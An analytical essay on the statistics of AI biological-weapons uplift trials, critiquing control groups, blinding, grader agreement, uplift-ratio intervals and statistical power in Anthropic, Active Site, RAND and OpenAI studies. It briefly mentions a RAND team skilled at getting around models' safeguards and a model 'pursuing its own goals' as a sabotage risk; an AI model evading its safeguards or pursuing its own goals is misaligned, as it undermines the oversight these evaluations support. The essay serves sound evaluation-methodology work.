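This threshold depends on the best participant, while the one in the protocol trial depends on the average. The best participant may be more relevant to a threat that needs only one capable person, but using the best result makes a larger trial more likely to cross the threshold. If one biologist in twenty could write such a plan with the model, a trial of ten would have a 40% chance of including at least one such person, and a trial of forty would have an 87% chance.

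Anthropic reports no control group for this trial. It says it measures uplift against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, but all ten participants had the new model. The graders could judge the quality of a plan, but they could only guess what its author would have written without the model. They might therefore credit the model for a good plan that a knowledgeable biologist wrote with little help.

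Anthropic's wording also requires results to differ from those of earlier models. If people had already written a credible plan with Opus 4.6, an equally credible plan with Mythos Preview would not meet the standard, even though both models would be dangerous.

### Comparing with an earlier model

A comparison with an earlier model measures only the improvement since that model. Suppose people with the internet alone average 30% on a task, and people using each of four successive models average 36%, 42%, 48% and 54%. The average with the newest model is about 1.13 times the average with the one before it (54 / 48), but 1.8 times the average with the internet alone (54 / 30).

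Small groups make each step even harder to detect. With ten people per group and a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups is 15 × √(2/10), or 6.7 points, which is larger than each 6-point step. The developer could find no significant difference from the previous model in four consecutive model reports, while the total gain grew to 24 points.

The measured improvement also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Mythos Preview users averaged 2.3 fewer critical failures than Opus 4.6 users, but only 1.3 fewer than Opus 4.5 users, even though Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 users had three days instead of four to fit in the same 16 hours, and Anthropic warns that differences in trial conditions may have affected the results. Chance could also explain the one-failure difference between the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 groups.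 In either case, some of the apparent improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview may come from an unusually poor result for Opus 4.6.

An earlier model with its public safeguards is still the right comparison for measuring what a release adds, but measuring the total gain requires a group without AI. The April protocol trial had such a group, and Anthropic says that Mythos Preview users wrote significantly better protocols than the six people in that group. The text omits the control group's average, so readers can tell how much Mythos Preview added over the earlier model but not how large the total gain was.

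### Blinding and agreement between graders

Graders are blinded if they don't know which group a piece of work came from. A grader who knows that a plan was written with a powerful new model may expect it to be good and score it generously. If this added 5 points to every plan in the treatment group, a true effect of 15 points would look like 20. A grader who distrusts AI might look harder for mistakes, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

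Removing names and group labels may not be enough to blind graders, because they can often recognise AI-written text. Researchers can put all submissions into the same format and, after grading, ask graders to guess which group each one came from. If the two groups are equal in size and graders guess right much more than half the time, the blinding failed. Where everyone used the new model, as in the scenario trial, researchers could mix in plans from earlier trials without telling graders which model each author had used.

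Graders may also disagree about what counts as a failure. Suppose two graders check ten protocols for 18 critical failures each and agree on 85% of the 180 decisions. If each grader marks a quarter of the items as failures, they would agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

(0.85 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The 85% is therefore only moderately good agreement.

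Disagreement between graders distorts comparisons most when different people grade different groups. A strict grader who marks 30% of the items as failures would report an average of 5.4 failures, while a lenient one who marks 24% of the same items would report 4.3. The 1.1 difference is almost half the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Using the same graders for all groups prevents this problem, and having several people grade each protocol reduces the remaining noise.

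For the protocol trial, Anthropic does not say who wrote or applied the rubric, how many people graded each protocol, whether they were blinded, or how well they agreed. For the scenario trial, it says the graders were external experts who worked independently, but not how many there were, whether they were blinded, or how well they agreed.

### Contractors and their rubrics

Developers often hire contractors to design or grade these tests, since few AI companies employ many virologists or biodefence specialists. An outside grader has less reason to want a particular model released, although a firm hoping for more work may not want to disappoint its client. If the same firm writes and applies the rubric, its graders will understand it well, but nobody else may notice if the rubric awards points for the wrong things.

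Anthropic worked with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science to develop two long virology tasks that models do alone. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of them in June 2026, just below the threshold of 0.80 and below Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic attributed the lower score to the newer model's shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that earn points under the rubric, and did not treat it as a real loss of ability.

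That explanation is plausible, but it means the score depends partly on how much detail a model writes down. The same could happen in an uplift trial, where people with AI can quickly produce long, detailed documents and may earn points for steps that a control group participant knows but doesn't write out. Counting critical failures separately reduces this problem, unless graders also treat an omitted step as a failure.

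### What replaced the trials in June 2026

Anthropic dropped the protocol trial from its June card for Claude Mythos 5 and gave no specific reason. The result would probably have made little difference to its decision about safeguards, because the trial tested help with known weapons, and Anthropic now assumes that its strongest models can provide such help unless there is compelling evidence that they can't. That assumption is cautious, but without the trial, readers can no longer track critical-failure counts from one model to the next.

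Anthropic ran the scenario trial again with five teams instead of ten individuals. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not have attributed even a large improvement over the April plans to the model, because each participant now also had two teammates with useful skills.

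In a new chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model, and a control group of three had only the internet. External experts graded their work. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the control group but gives no scores for either group. With only three people in the control group, one unusually weak chemist's score would count for a third of its average.

Anthropic's strongest evidence of expert-level help with new weapons came from an earlier round of the crop-disease exercise it later repeated for Mythos 5.1. Six biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, had 16 hours for the task. Two of the three teams with general biologists outscored all three teams with specialists. Anthropic says this suggests that the model "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". But every team had the model, so the exercise does not show how large the difference would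 have been without it. General biologists might have done nearly as well as specialists anyway.

Graders also estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) repeated the average, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the card, converted it to 580 hours, compared with 16 hours with the model, which suggests a 36-fold speedup. Each team had two people, so the work took 32 person-hours with the model. If the graders meant 72.5 days of work for one person, the model reduced labour about 18-fold. Both figures depend on the graders' estimate, since nobody did the task without AI.

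### The September and November cards

The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 does not include either April trial among its evaluations. Anthropic says in the card that it may omit uplift trials for models that "do not push the frontier", because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. It does not give this as its reason for omitting them for Mythos 5.1, and the reason fits poorly because Anthropic also calls the model its most capable yet and says that it advances the frontier in several areas. However, Anthropic found only modest gains in biology and chemistry.

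In the September round of the crop-disease exercise, where the specialist teams had a slight lead, the same graders rated every team and could not reliably tell which submissions came from specialists. This suggests that the graders hadn't been told which teams were specialists, although Anthropic doesn't mention blinding. Seven of the nine participants who answered said that the task would have been impossible without the model. Such statements are a weak substitute for a control group, because people may not know what they could have done in the same time without AI.

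Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says they are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes results from the new card for two other exercises with 16 participants each, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. It quotes nothing from either of the April trials.

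Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions made with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for those made with Opus 5.5. Yet no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 on feasibility. A model can raise the time estimate by adding analysis that would take people a long time to reproduce, even if the plan still wouldn't work. The estimate for Mythos 5 in June was 72.5 days, but the task was different, so the lower figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 saves people less work.

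Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model remains below the threshold for help with new weapons, but asks what higher number would have put it above. He also doubts that this method would reveal a dangerous model in advance. If Anthropic said before the next exercise what feasibility score would change its decision, readers could at least check whether the model had reached it.

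## Uncertainty intervals and decision thresholds in small trials

A developer can publish a decision threshold in advance and still run a trial too small to show whether the model is above or below it. This happened with Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model report gives the groups' average scores and the threshold, so readers can check how much the trial could have shown.

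### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Two other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards, either Opus 4 or the less capable Sonnet 4. The participants came from Sepal AI and Mercor, two firms that supply contractors to AI companies. They could use any software but received no guidance on how to use it. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

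| Group | Average score | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic's threat analysis found that an uplift ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was about 10% below the lower threshold. All participants, including those with Opus 4, made critical errors.

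Anthropic does not give the exact size of each group, or say how it assigned people to groups or whether Deloitte's graders knew which plans came from which group. The calculations below assume nine people per group and use a ratio of 2.52, calculated from the rounded published averages (63 / 25).

### What "± 13" could mean

Anthropic does not define the "± 13" either. It could be the standard deviation of the participants' scores, the standard error of their average (a third as large in a group of nine), or the half-width of a 95% confidence interval (about twice the standard error). Habibzadeh (2025) notes in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* that scientists commonly report an average with either a standard deviation or a standard error.

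Medical researchers sometimes leave "±" undefined too. Manovic, Immelsjö and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting the standard error of the mean*, found this in 12 of 487 articles from three journals. Readers who guess its meaning wrong can badly misjudge the precision of a result. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* (2014), one standard error either side of the average gives a 68% confidence interval in large samples, but only a 58% interval with three people. With nine people, it is about 65%, not the 95% that many readers would assume.

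The 13 points are unlikely to be the standard error, because the standard deviation among the nine people in the control group would then be 13 × √9 = 39 points. For the group to average 25% with that much variation, roughly two people would have to score above 90% and the other seven below 10%, which is hard to believe of novices with only the internet.

Choosing between the other two meanings is harder. Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic reports that Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% ± 0.30% of harmful requests. Each response is either harmless or not, so the standard deviation of single responses would be about 12 points, and the 0.30 must describe the precision of the average. Anthropic may have used "±" the same way for the trial or switched to the standard deviation.

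### The interval for an uplift ratio

An uplift ratio has a confidence interval, just as an average does. Friedrich, Adhikari and Beyene (2008), in *The ratio of means method as an alternative to mean differences*, give a simple formula for it, which they developed for combining medical trials. It first calculates an interval for the logarithm of the ratio:

ln(R) ± 1.96 × √((SE_T / M_T)² + (SE_C / M_C)²)

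M_T and M_C are the average scores of the treatment and control groups, and SE_T and SE_C are the standard errors of those averages. R is the uplift ratio, M_T / M_C, ln is the natural logarithm, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for a 95% interval. Each fraction under the root is a relative standard error, which is the standard error as a share of the average. Logarithms suit ratios because doubling and halving are changes of equal size on a log scale. The exponential function then converts both ends of the interval back into ratios.

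Suppose 13 points is the standard deviation. The standard error of each average is then 13 / √9 = 4.33 points. That is 17.3% of the control group's average (4.33 / 25) and 6.9% of the treatment group's (4.33 / 63). The square root of 0.173² + 0.069² is 0.186, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.366. The exponential of 0.366 is about 1.44, so the interval runs from the measured ratio divided by 1.44 to the ratio multiplied by 1.44, or about 1.7 to 3.6.

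The same steps give the intervals for the other two meanings:

| Meaning of "± 13" | Standard error of each average | 95% interval for the ratio | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 4.3 points | 1.7 to 3.6 | 26 to 50 points |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 6.6 points | 1.4 to 4.4 | 20 to 56 points |
| Standard error | 13 points | 0.8 to 7.5 | 2 to 74 points |

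The threshold of 2.8 lies inside all three intervals for the ratio, so whatever Anthropic meant by "±", the trial could not show whether the true ratio was above or below the threshold. If 13 points is the standard deviation, Anthropic would have needed about 110 people per group to bring the upper end of the interval around 2.52 down to 2.8.

The trial showed that Opus 4 helped people write better plans. On either plausible meaning, the whole interval for the ratio is above 1, and the groups differ by at least 20 points. The upper threshold of 5 is also outside both intervals.

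These intervals are slightly too narrow, because 1.96 is the multiplier for large samples. With nine people per group, a multiplier of about 2.2 is more accurate, which widens the interval based on the standard deviation to between 1.7 and 3.8. Friedrich and colleagues tested their formula on simulated sets of trials with ten people per group. When the true effect was the same in every trial, the combined 95% intervals contained it 90% to 96% of the time, so the approximation is good enough here. But no formula of this kind accounts for errors caused by a lenient grader or a control group that secretly uses AI.

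### Why a low control score makes the ratio unstable

Most of the uncertainty in Opus 4's ratio comes from the control group. Both groups have the same "± 13", but 13 points is about half of the control group's average and only a fifth of the treatment group's. The ratio would have reached 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, which could have happened if one participant had scored 22.5 points lower. With the control average unchanged, the treatment group would have needed to average 70%, which is 63 more points in total across nine people.

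The problem gets worse as the control score falls. In each row of this invented example, the model adds 38 points:

| Control group | Treatment group | Uplift ratio | Ratio if the control group scored 2 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 1.76 | 1.83 |
| 25% | 63% | 2.52 | 2.74 |
| 5% | 43% | 8.60 | 14.33 |

A drop in the control score from 5% to 3%, which could easily be luck, raises the ratio by two thirds. Friedrich and colleagues warn that very small control averages can produce extremely large ratios and bias the results upwards. If the control group scores zero, the ratio is undefined.

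The ratio also depends on how many easy points the rubric contains. Suppose a grader adds items that everyone gets right, which make up a fifth of the new total. A control score of 25% becomes 0.8 × 25 + 20 = 40%, and a treatment score of 63% becomes about 70%. The ratio falls from 2.52 to 1.76, although the plans have not changed. The difference also falls, but less sharply, from 38 points to 30.

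Changing the rubric had a large effect on the ratio. In its card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, Anthropic reported a ratio of about 2.1. Participants from Sepal AI averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic's employees averaged 27% and 57%. Deloitte later updated the rubric, and the Opus 4 card gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio as 1.53. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's ratio by the same proportion, it would have been about 3.5, well above the threshold of 2.8. Anthropic kept that threshold under both rubrics and does not explain what Deloitte changed.

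Developers should therefore report the absolute difference as well as the ratio. For Opus 4, readers can see from "38 points, from 25% to 63%" how much the plans improved and how low the starting point was. The difference alone can mislead, though, because a model that raises someone's chance of success from 1% to 5% adds only 4 points but makes success five times as likely.

### Where the thresholds came from

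Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, criticised the thresholds as well as the missing rubric. They pointed out that five times the control group's 25% would be 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. If they can't, the highest possible ratio in this trial was 4, and no model could have reached the upper threshold of 5.

The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card partly explains this. Anthropic says its threat analysis concerned a "real-world" uplift trial. A novice's chance of carrying out a real attack may be far below 20%, so a fivefold increase would be possible. Anthropic then adopted a similar threshold for written plans. It considered this cautious because a written plan leaves out practical obstacles such as getting materials and learning laboratory skills.

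A ratio of scores may be very different from a ratio of success rates. Suppose a project has five steps, all of which must work, and people get each step right 25% of the time without a model and 63% of the time with one. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing rises from 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, to 0.63⁵, or about 10%. A ratio of about 2.5 on each step becomes a ratio of about 100 for the whole project. But if every plan also contains a mistake that makes the project fail, nobody succeeds with or without the model. Anthropic says it is not sure how uplift in a test translates into the real world. Its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model that it does not include in the card.

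The card also gives a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to the ratio of 5, but doesn't define the term. Ho and Berg guessed that it means the difference between the groups' scores divided by the treatment group's score. This would fit, because a ratio of 5 then gives (5 − 1) / 5 = 0.8. Opus 4 would have scored 0.60 under this definition. The figure might instead come from the earlier card, in which Anthropic had registered in advance that an average score of 80% in the group with the model would indicate a dangerous capability. Opus 4 scored 0.63 on that scale. Both scores are below 0.8, but a stronger model could be above the threshold under one definition and below it under the other.

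### How Anthropic used the result

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out" the need for stronger protections. It released Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which adds filters against weapons-related requests and stronger security against theft of the model. It kept the ordinary protections for Sonnet 4, which had a ratio of 1.70.

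When Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, it explained that its policy requires them if a model reaches the threshold for a dangerous capability, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Under this rule, a small trial with a wide uncertainty interval makes stricter safeguards more likely, so a developer that wants to avoid them has a reason to run a larger trial. If a developer needed safeguards only after proving that a model was dangerous, small trials would make them easier to avoid.

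Anthropic does not say how far below 2.8 would have been far enough. A simple rule would require the whole 95% interval to lie below the threshold. Under that rule, with nine people per group, a control average of 25% and a standard deviation of 13 points, the measured ratio would have to be about 1.9 or less.

Whether Sonnet 4 passes this test depends on what "±" means. If the figures are standard deviations, the interval for its ratio runs from 1.1 to 2.5, and the trial supports Anthropic's decision to keep the ordinary protections. If they are half-widths of 95% intervals, the interval runs from 0.9 to 3.0, and the trial by itself cannot rule out a ratio above 2.8.

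The trial was only part of the evidence for both decisions. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models over three days. According to Anthropic, they found substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in some areas but only limited improvement in Sonnet 4. Opus 4 also did much better than earlier models on two long virology tasks.

It is also unclear whether a somewhat lower ratio would have changed the outcome for Opus 4. Two months before the release, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) described the company's models as getting closer to the threshold for stricter safeguards. Anthropic later said that it had decided in the lead-up to the release to launch Opus 4 with those safeguards, which let it develop and test them before it was sure it needed them.

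### Acting on weak evidence

Ho and Berg concluded that the available tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still considered Anthropic's precautions largely justified, because the tests did not rule this out either. The two conclusions are compatible if a missed danger would do much more harm than unnecessary safeguards.

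Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit whether or not the model is dangerous, and prevent an expected loss of 10 units if it is. They are then worth adding if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 10%.

The trial gives a rough estimate of that chance, if "dangerous" means a true ratio above 2.8. On the logarithmic scale, 2.8 is 0.105 above the measured ratio of 2.52. The calculation assumes that all values of the logarithm seemed equally likely before the trial. If 13 points is the standard deviation, the difference is 0.105 / 0.186 = 0.56 standard errors, and the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2.8 is about 29%. If 13 points is the half-width of a 95% interval, the chance is about 36%. Both are well above 10%, even though the best single estimate is that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

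For Sonnet 4, the same calculation gives about 0.4% or 4%, depending on the meaning of "±", so the safeguards would not be worth their cost. But if the loss were 1,000 units instead of 10, a 0.1% chance would be enough to justify them, and Sonnet 4 would need them too. A developer that appeals only to the size of a possible catastrophe can justify safeguards for almost any model. To decide which models need them, it has to estimate both the probability and the cost, and both estimates are very uncertain. In September 2025, Anthropic placed AI-assisted biological attacks among low-probability, high-impact risks and said that its own staff disagreed about how large the risk was.

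The safeguards for Opus 4 had fairly minor drawbacks by comparison. Anthropic expected a moderate increase in computing costs and some mistaken blocks on legitimate questions. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. Because a company can switch off an unnecessary filter later but cannot take back dangerous advice once someone has used it, caution makes sense while the evidence is weak, provided that the company keeps testing. Anthropic's later trials used different tasks and outcomes, so they cannot show whether Opus 4's true ratio was above 2.8.

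Anthropic was uncertain whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, but it did not treat the threshold for that capability as crossed. Treating it as crossed would have required a detailed case that the company had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. However, Anthropic had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its decision would not rest on the threshold judgment alone.

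## Statistical power and trials that find no effect

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Detecting an effect usually means getting a statistically significant result, one that would occur less than 5% of the time if the model made no difference. A trial with 30% power misses a real effect of that size 70% of the time, and the developer can then truthfully report that it found no significant uplift.

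In the invented trial with five laboratory steps, 5 of 20 people without the model and 11 of 20 with it completed at least three steps. Suppose these rates, 25% and 55%, are the true success rates. If the developer repeated the trial many times with new groups of 20, only about 65% of the trials would find a significant improvement, even though the model more than doubles the success rate.

### How many people a trial needs

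Researchers who want to compare two success rates can estimate the number of people they need in each group:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p_C(1 − p_C) + p_T(1 − p_T)] / (p_T − p_C)²

Here p_C and p_T are the success rates they expect in the control and treatment groups. The value of z_α depends on the significance test. It is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test, which looks only for an improvement, and 1.96 for a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction. The value of z_β depends on the power they want. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual outcomes vary by chance.

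For a one-sided test with 90% power, (1.645 + 1.28)² is about 8.56. With success rates of 25% and 55%, the formula gives 8.56 × (0.1875 + 0.2475) / 0.30², or 42 people per group, which is more than twice as many as the invented trial had.

Trials must be far larger when successes are rare, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between the two groups' success rates. Researchers need 86 people per group to detect a doubling from 20% to 40%, but about 1,240 per group to detect a doubling from 2% to 4%. They must guess both rates before the trial starts, and an optimistic guess leads to a trial that is too small.

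### The Active Site trial

This happened in the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The research group Active Site ran it from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In a post for METR (2026), a co-author explained that it was unclear whether AI's high benchmark scores meant novices could use it to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

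An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and they had to work out which materials to request. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The trial was unusually careful. The researchers registered it before it began and registered the detailed analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the staff who assessed them could not tell which came from people with AI. Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, 12 in the control group and 13 in the AI group. The researchers counted them as failures unless they had already succeeded.

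The main outcome was success on all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Only nine people managed it:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
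| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The AI group did worse on the main outcome, but two more completions in that group would have put it ahead.

### How the planning failed

The researchers had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They based these figures on pilot simulations and calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90% power.

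They expected 53% of the control group to succeed at cell culture, and 55% did. But they expected 58.5% to succeed at DNA assembly and 42% at virus production, and the actual rates were 18% and 12%. The main outcome required success on all three tasks, so the two errors compounded.

The formula shows how much the expected rates matter:

| Expected rates | Where they come from | People per group for 90% power |
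|---|---|---|
| 18.8% and 40.4% | The researchers' plan | 73 |
| 12.0% and 27.0% | Forecasts by experts and skilled forecasters | 116 |
| 6.6% and 17.4% | Actual control rate, AI triples the odds | 150 |
| 6.6% and 12.3% | Actual control rate, AI doubles the odds | 437 |
| 6.6% and 9.3% | Actual control rate, AI raises success 1.42-fold | 1,640 |

The researchers' 75 comes from a slightly different version of the formula, which gives 440 instead of 437 for a doubling of the odds. Both versions use a one-sided 5% test. A two-sided test would need about 540 people per group. The researchers also replaced their planned test with Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better but is stricter. It would need roughly 470 people per group.

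The Active Site researchers estimated that their trial, with 76 or 77 people per group, had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. Such a calculation can be circular if it uses the effect observed in the trial, because a small observed effect then always implies low power. The researchers avoided this by taking only the control group's success rate from the trial and choosing the effect sizes themselves.

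The estimate of 440 is itself rough because it depends on only five successes in the control group. The 95% interval for the control rate runs from about 3% to 14%. The trial would need about 230 people per group at the top of that range and about 960 at the bottom.

A trial with 440 people per group, at 156 hours each, would take about 137,000 hours of participants' time. Making success more common would allow a smaller trial. If the control group's success rate were 30%, about 150 people per group could be enough to detect a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers suggest larger pilots to reduce the guesswork and longer trials to give more people time to finish.

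### What "no significant difference" means

A developer with this result can say that the trial did not show an uplift, but not that it showed there was none. For the core tasks, the p-value was 0.759, meaning that a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time if AI made no difference. This is not the probability that AI makes no difference.

Suppose someone believed before the trial that there was a 50% chance that AI doubles the odds of success and a 50% chance that it does nothing. A trial with 36% power finds no significant effect 64% of the time if AI doubles the odds, and about 95% of the time if it does nothing. After a non-significant result, the chance that AI doubles the odds is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95), or about 40%, which is only slightly lower than before the trial. With 90% power, the chance would have fallen to about 10%.

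The number of successes in each group is more informative than the words "not significant". If nine people succeed and exactly four of them are in the AI group, that split is only 0.42 times as likely if AI doubles the odds of success as it is if AI has no effect. Someone who considered these two possibilities equally likely before the trial would lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 30%, which still leaves it quite plausible.

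The interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, leads to a similar conclusion. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for a ratio of 40.4 / 18.8 = 2.15, which is inside the interval, so the trial could not rule out the relative improvement it was designed to find.

### Why the trial is still informative

The trial did rule out the absolute increase of 21.6 percentage points that the researchers had hoped to detect. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a decrease of 9.9 points to an increase of 6.9. The AI group's success rate was 5.2%, with an interval of about 2% to 13%, well below both the 40.4% in the plan and the forecast of 27%. Few novices like these could complete the core tasks in eight weeks with mid-2025 models, regardless of how much the models helped.

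The researchers concluded that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". This is a fair summary in percentage points, but a reader could easily think it rules out a doubling of the completion rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* more carefully says that AI gave no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure, but that the results "suggest a positive trend".

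That trend comes mostly from partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anybody who reaches the fourth step of a task has also reached the first three, so a few people who started well could put their group ahead on many steps at once. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average.

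The transcripts show that people with AI requested their first materials for DNA assembly sooner than the control group, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate, because the models often suggested the wrong ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that wrong advice was frequent. A lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only reason that AI did not help more. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect.

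The trial also seems to have reduced disagreement about biological risk. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts moved closer together after the forecasters saw the results. But the forecasters also saw each other's forecasts, which could have had the same effect without the trial. They also predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely.

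### The pooled estimate

Because so few people completed the core tasks, the researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions are right. The estimated probability of a positive effect was 85.5%.

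Combining the tasks makes good use of the data, since every participant contributes several results instead of a single failure. The researchers tried four statistical models and sensibly picked the one that best predicted data left out of the fit. The other three gave broadly similar overall estimates. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people succeeded, so the estimate of 1.42 is best treated as a hypothesis for the next trial.

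It also measures something different from the main outcome. If AI raised the chance of success 1.42-fold on each of three independent tasks, it would raise the chance of completing all three by a factor of 1.42³, or almost threefold.

### The RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024

Two earlier studies also found no significant difference, and both had much less power than their headlines suggested. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND, a policy research organisation. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans over seven weeks, with each person working up to 80 hours. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9.

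The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference of 0.22 points with a p-value of 0.64. The published scores give a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. With so few teams, the study had a 90% chance of detecting a true difference only if it was at least about 1.7 points, almost half the average score.

Differences between teams added to the noise. Three extra teams took part outside the main comparison. Two had little experience with biology or language models, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, made up of people skilled at getting around models' safeguards, had the highest score, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues credit this mainly to careful reading of scientific papers, but the team also skipped a round of discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than 0.5 points on average. The researchers concluded that who was on a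 team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

Mouton and colleagues also concluded that the models were not capable of helping to plan such an attack. The low scores partly support this, since no plan was good enough to work, but the non-significant difference adds very little support. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so the study is even weaker evidence of what that model could have done without safeguards.

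OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had more participants but much less time. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university biology course answered written questions about five stages of making a biological threat, in sessions of up to five hours. Half of each group could use GPT-4, and the biologists in that half had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

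GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. OpenAI reported that none of these gains was statistically significant and described the uplift as mild at most. It acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects.

Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the same differences could have been significant with more participants. He also criticised the OpenAI study's scoring rule that gave participants who missed an early step no credit for later ones. Such a rule may be realistic, but it discards information, and that loss matters most in a small study.

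### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

OpenAI measured five outcomes on five tasks in two groups of people, which makes 50 tests if it tested each combination separately. If GPT-4 had no effect, the chance of at least one false positive would be 92% with 50 independent tests, compared with about 19% with four.

OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, for example, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.1%. OpenAI does not state the number of tests or the threshold it used. The correction makes false positives less likely but also reduces power. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% threshold has only about a 43% chance at 0.1%, and would need 2.2 times as many participants to get back to 90%.

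OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy and had not corrected for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that this was the test that mattered. He argued that the study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and that researchers need no correction for a single question. In his view, OpenAI's analysis understated the risk.

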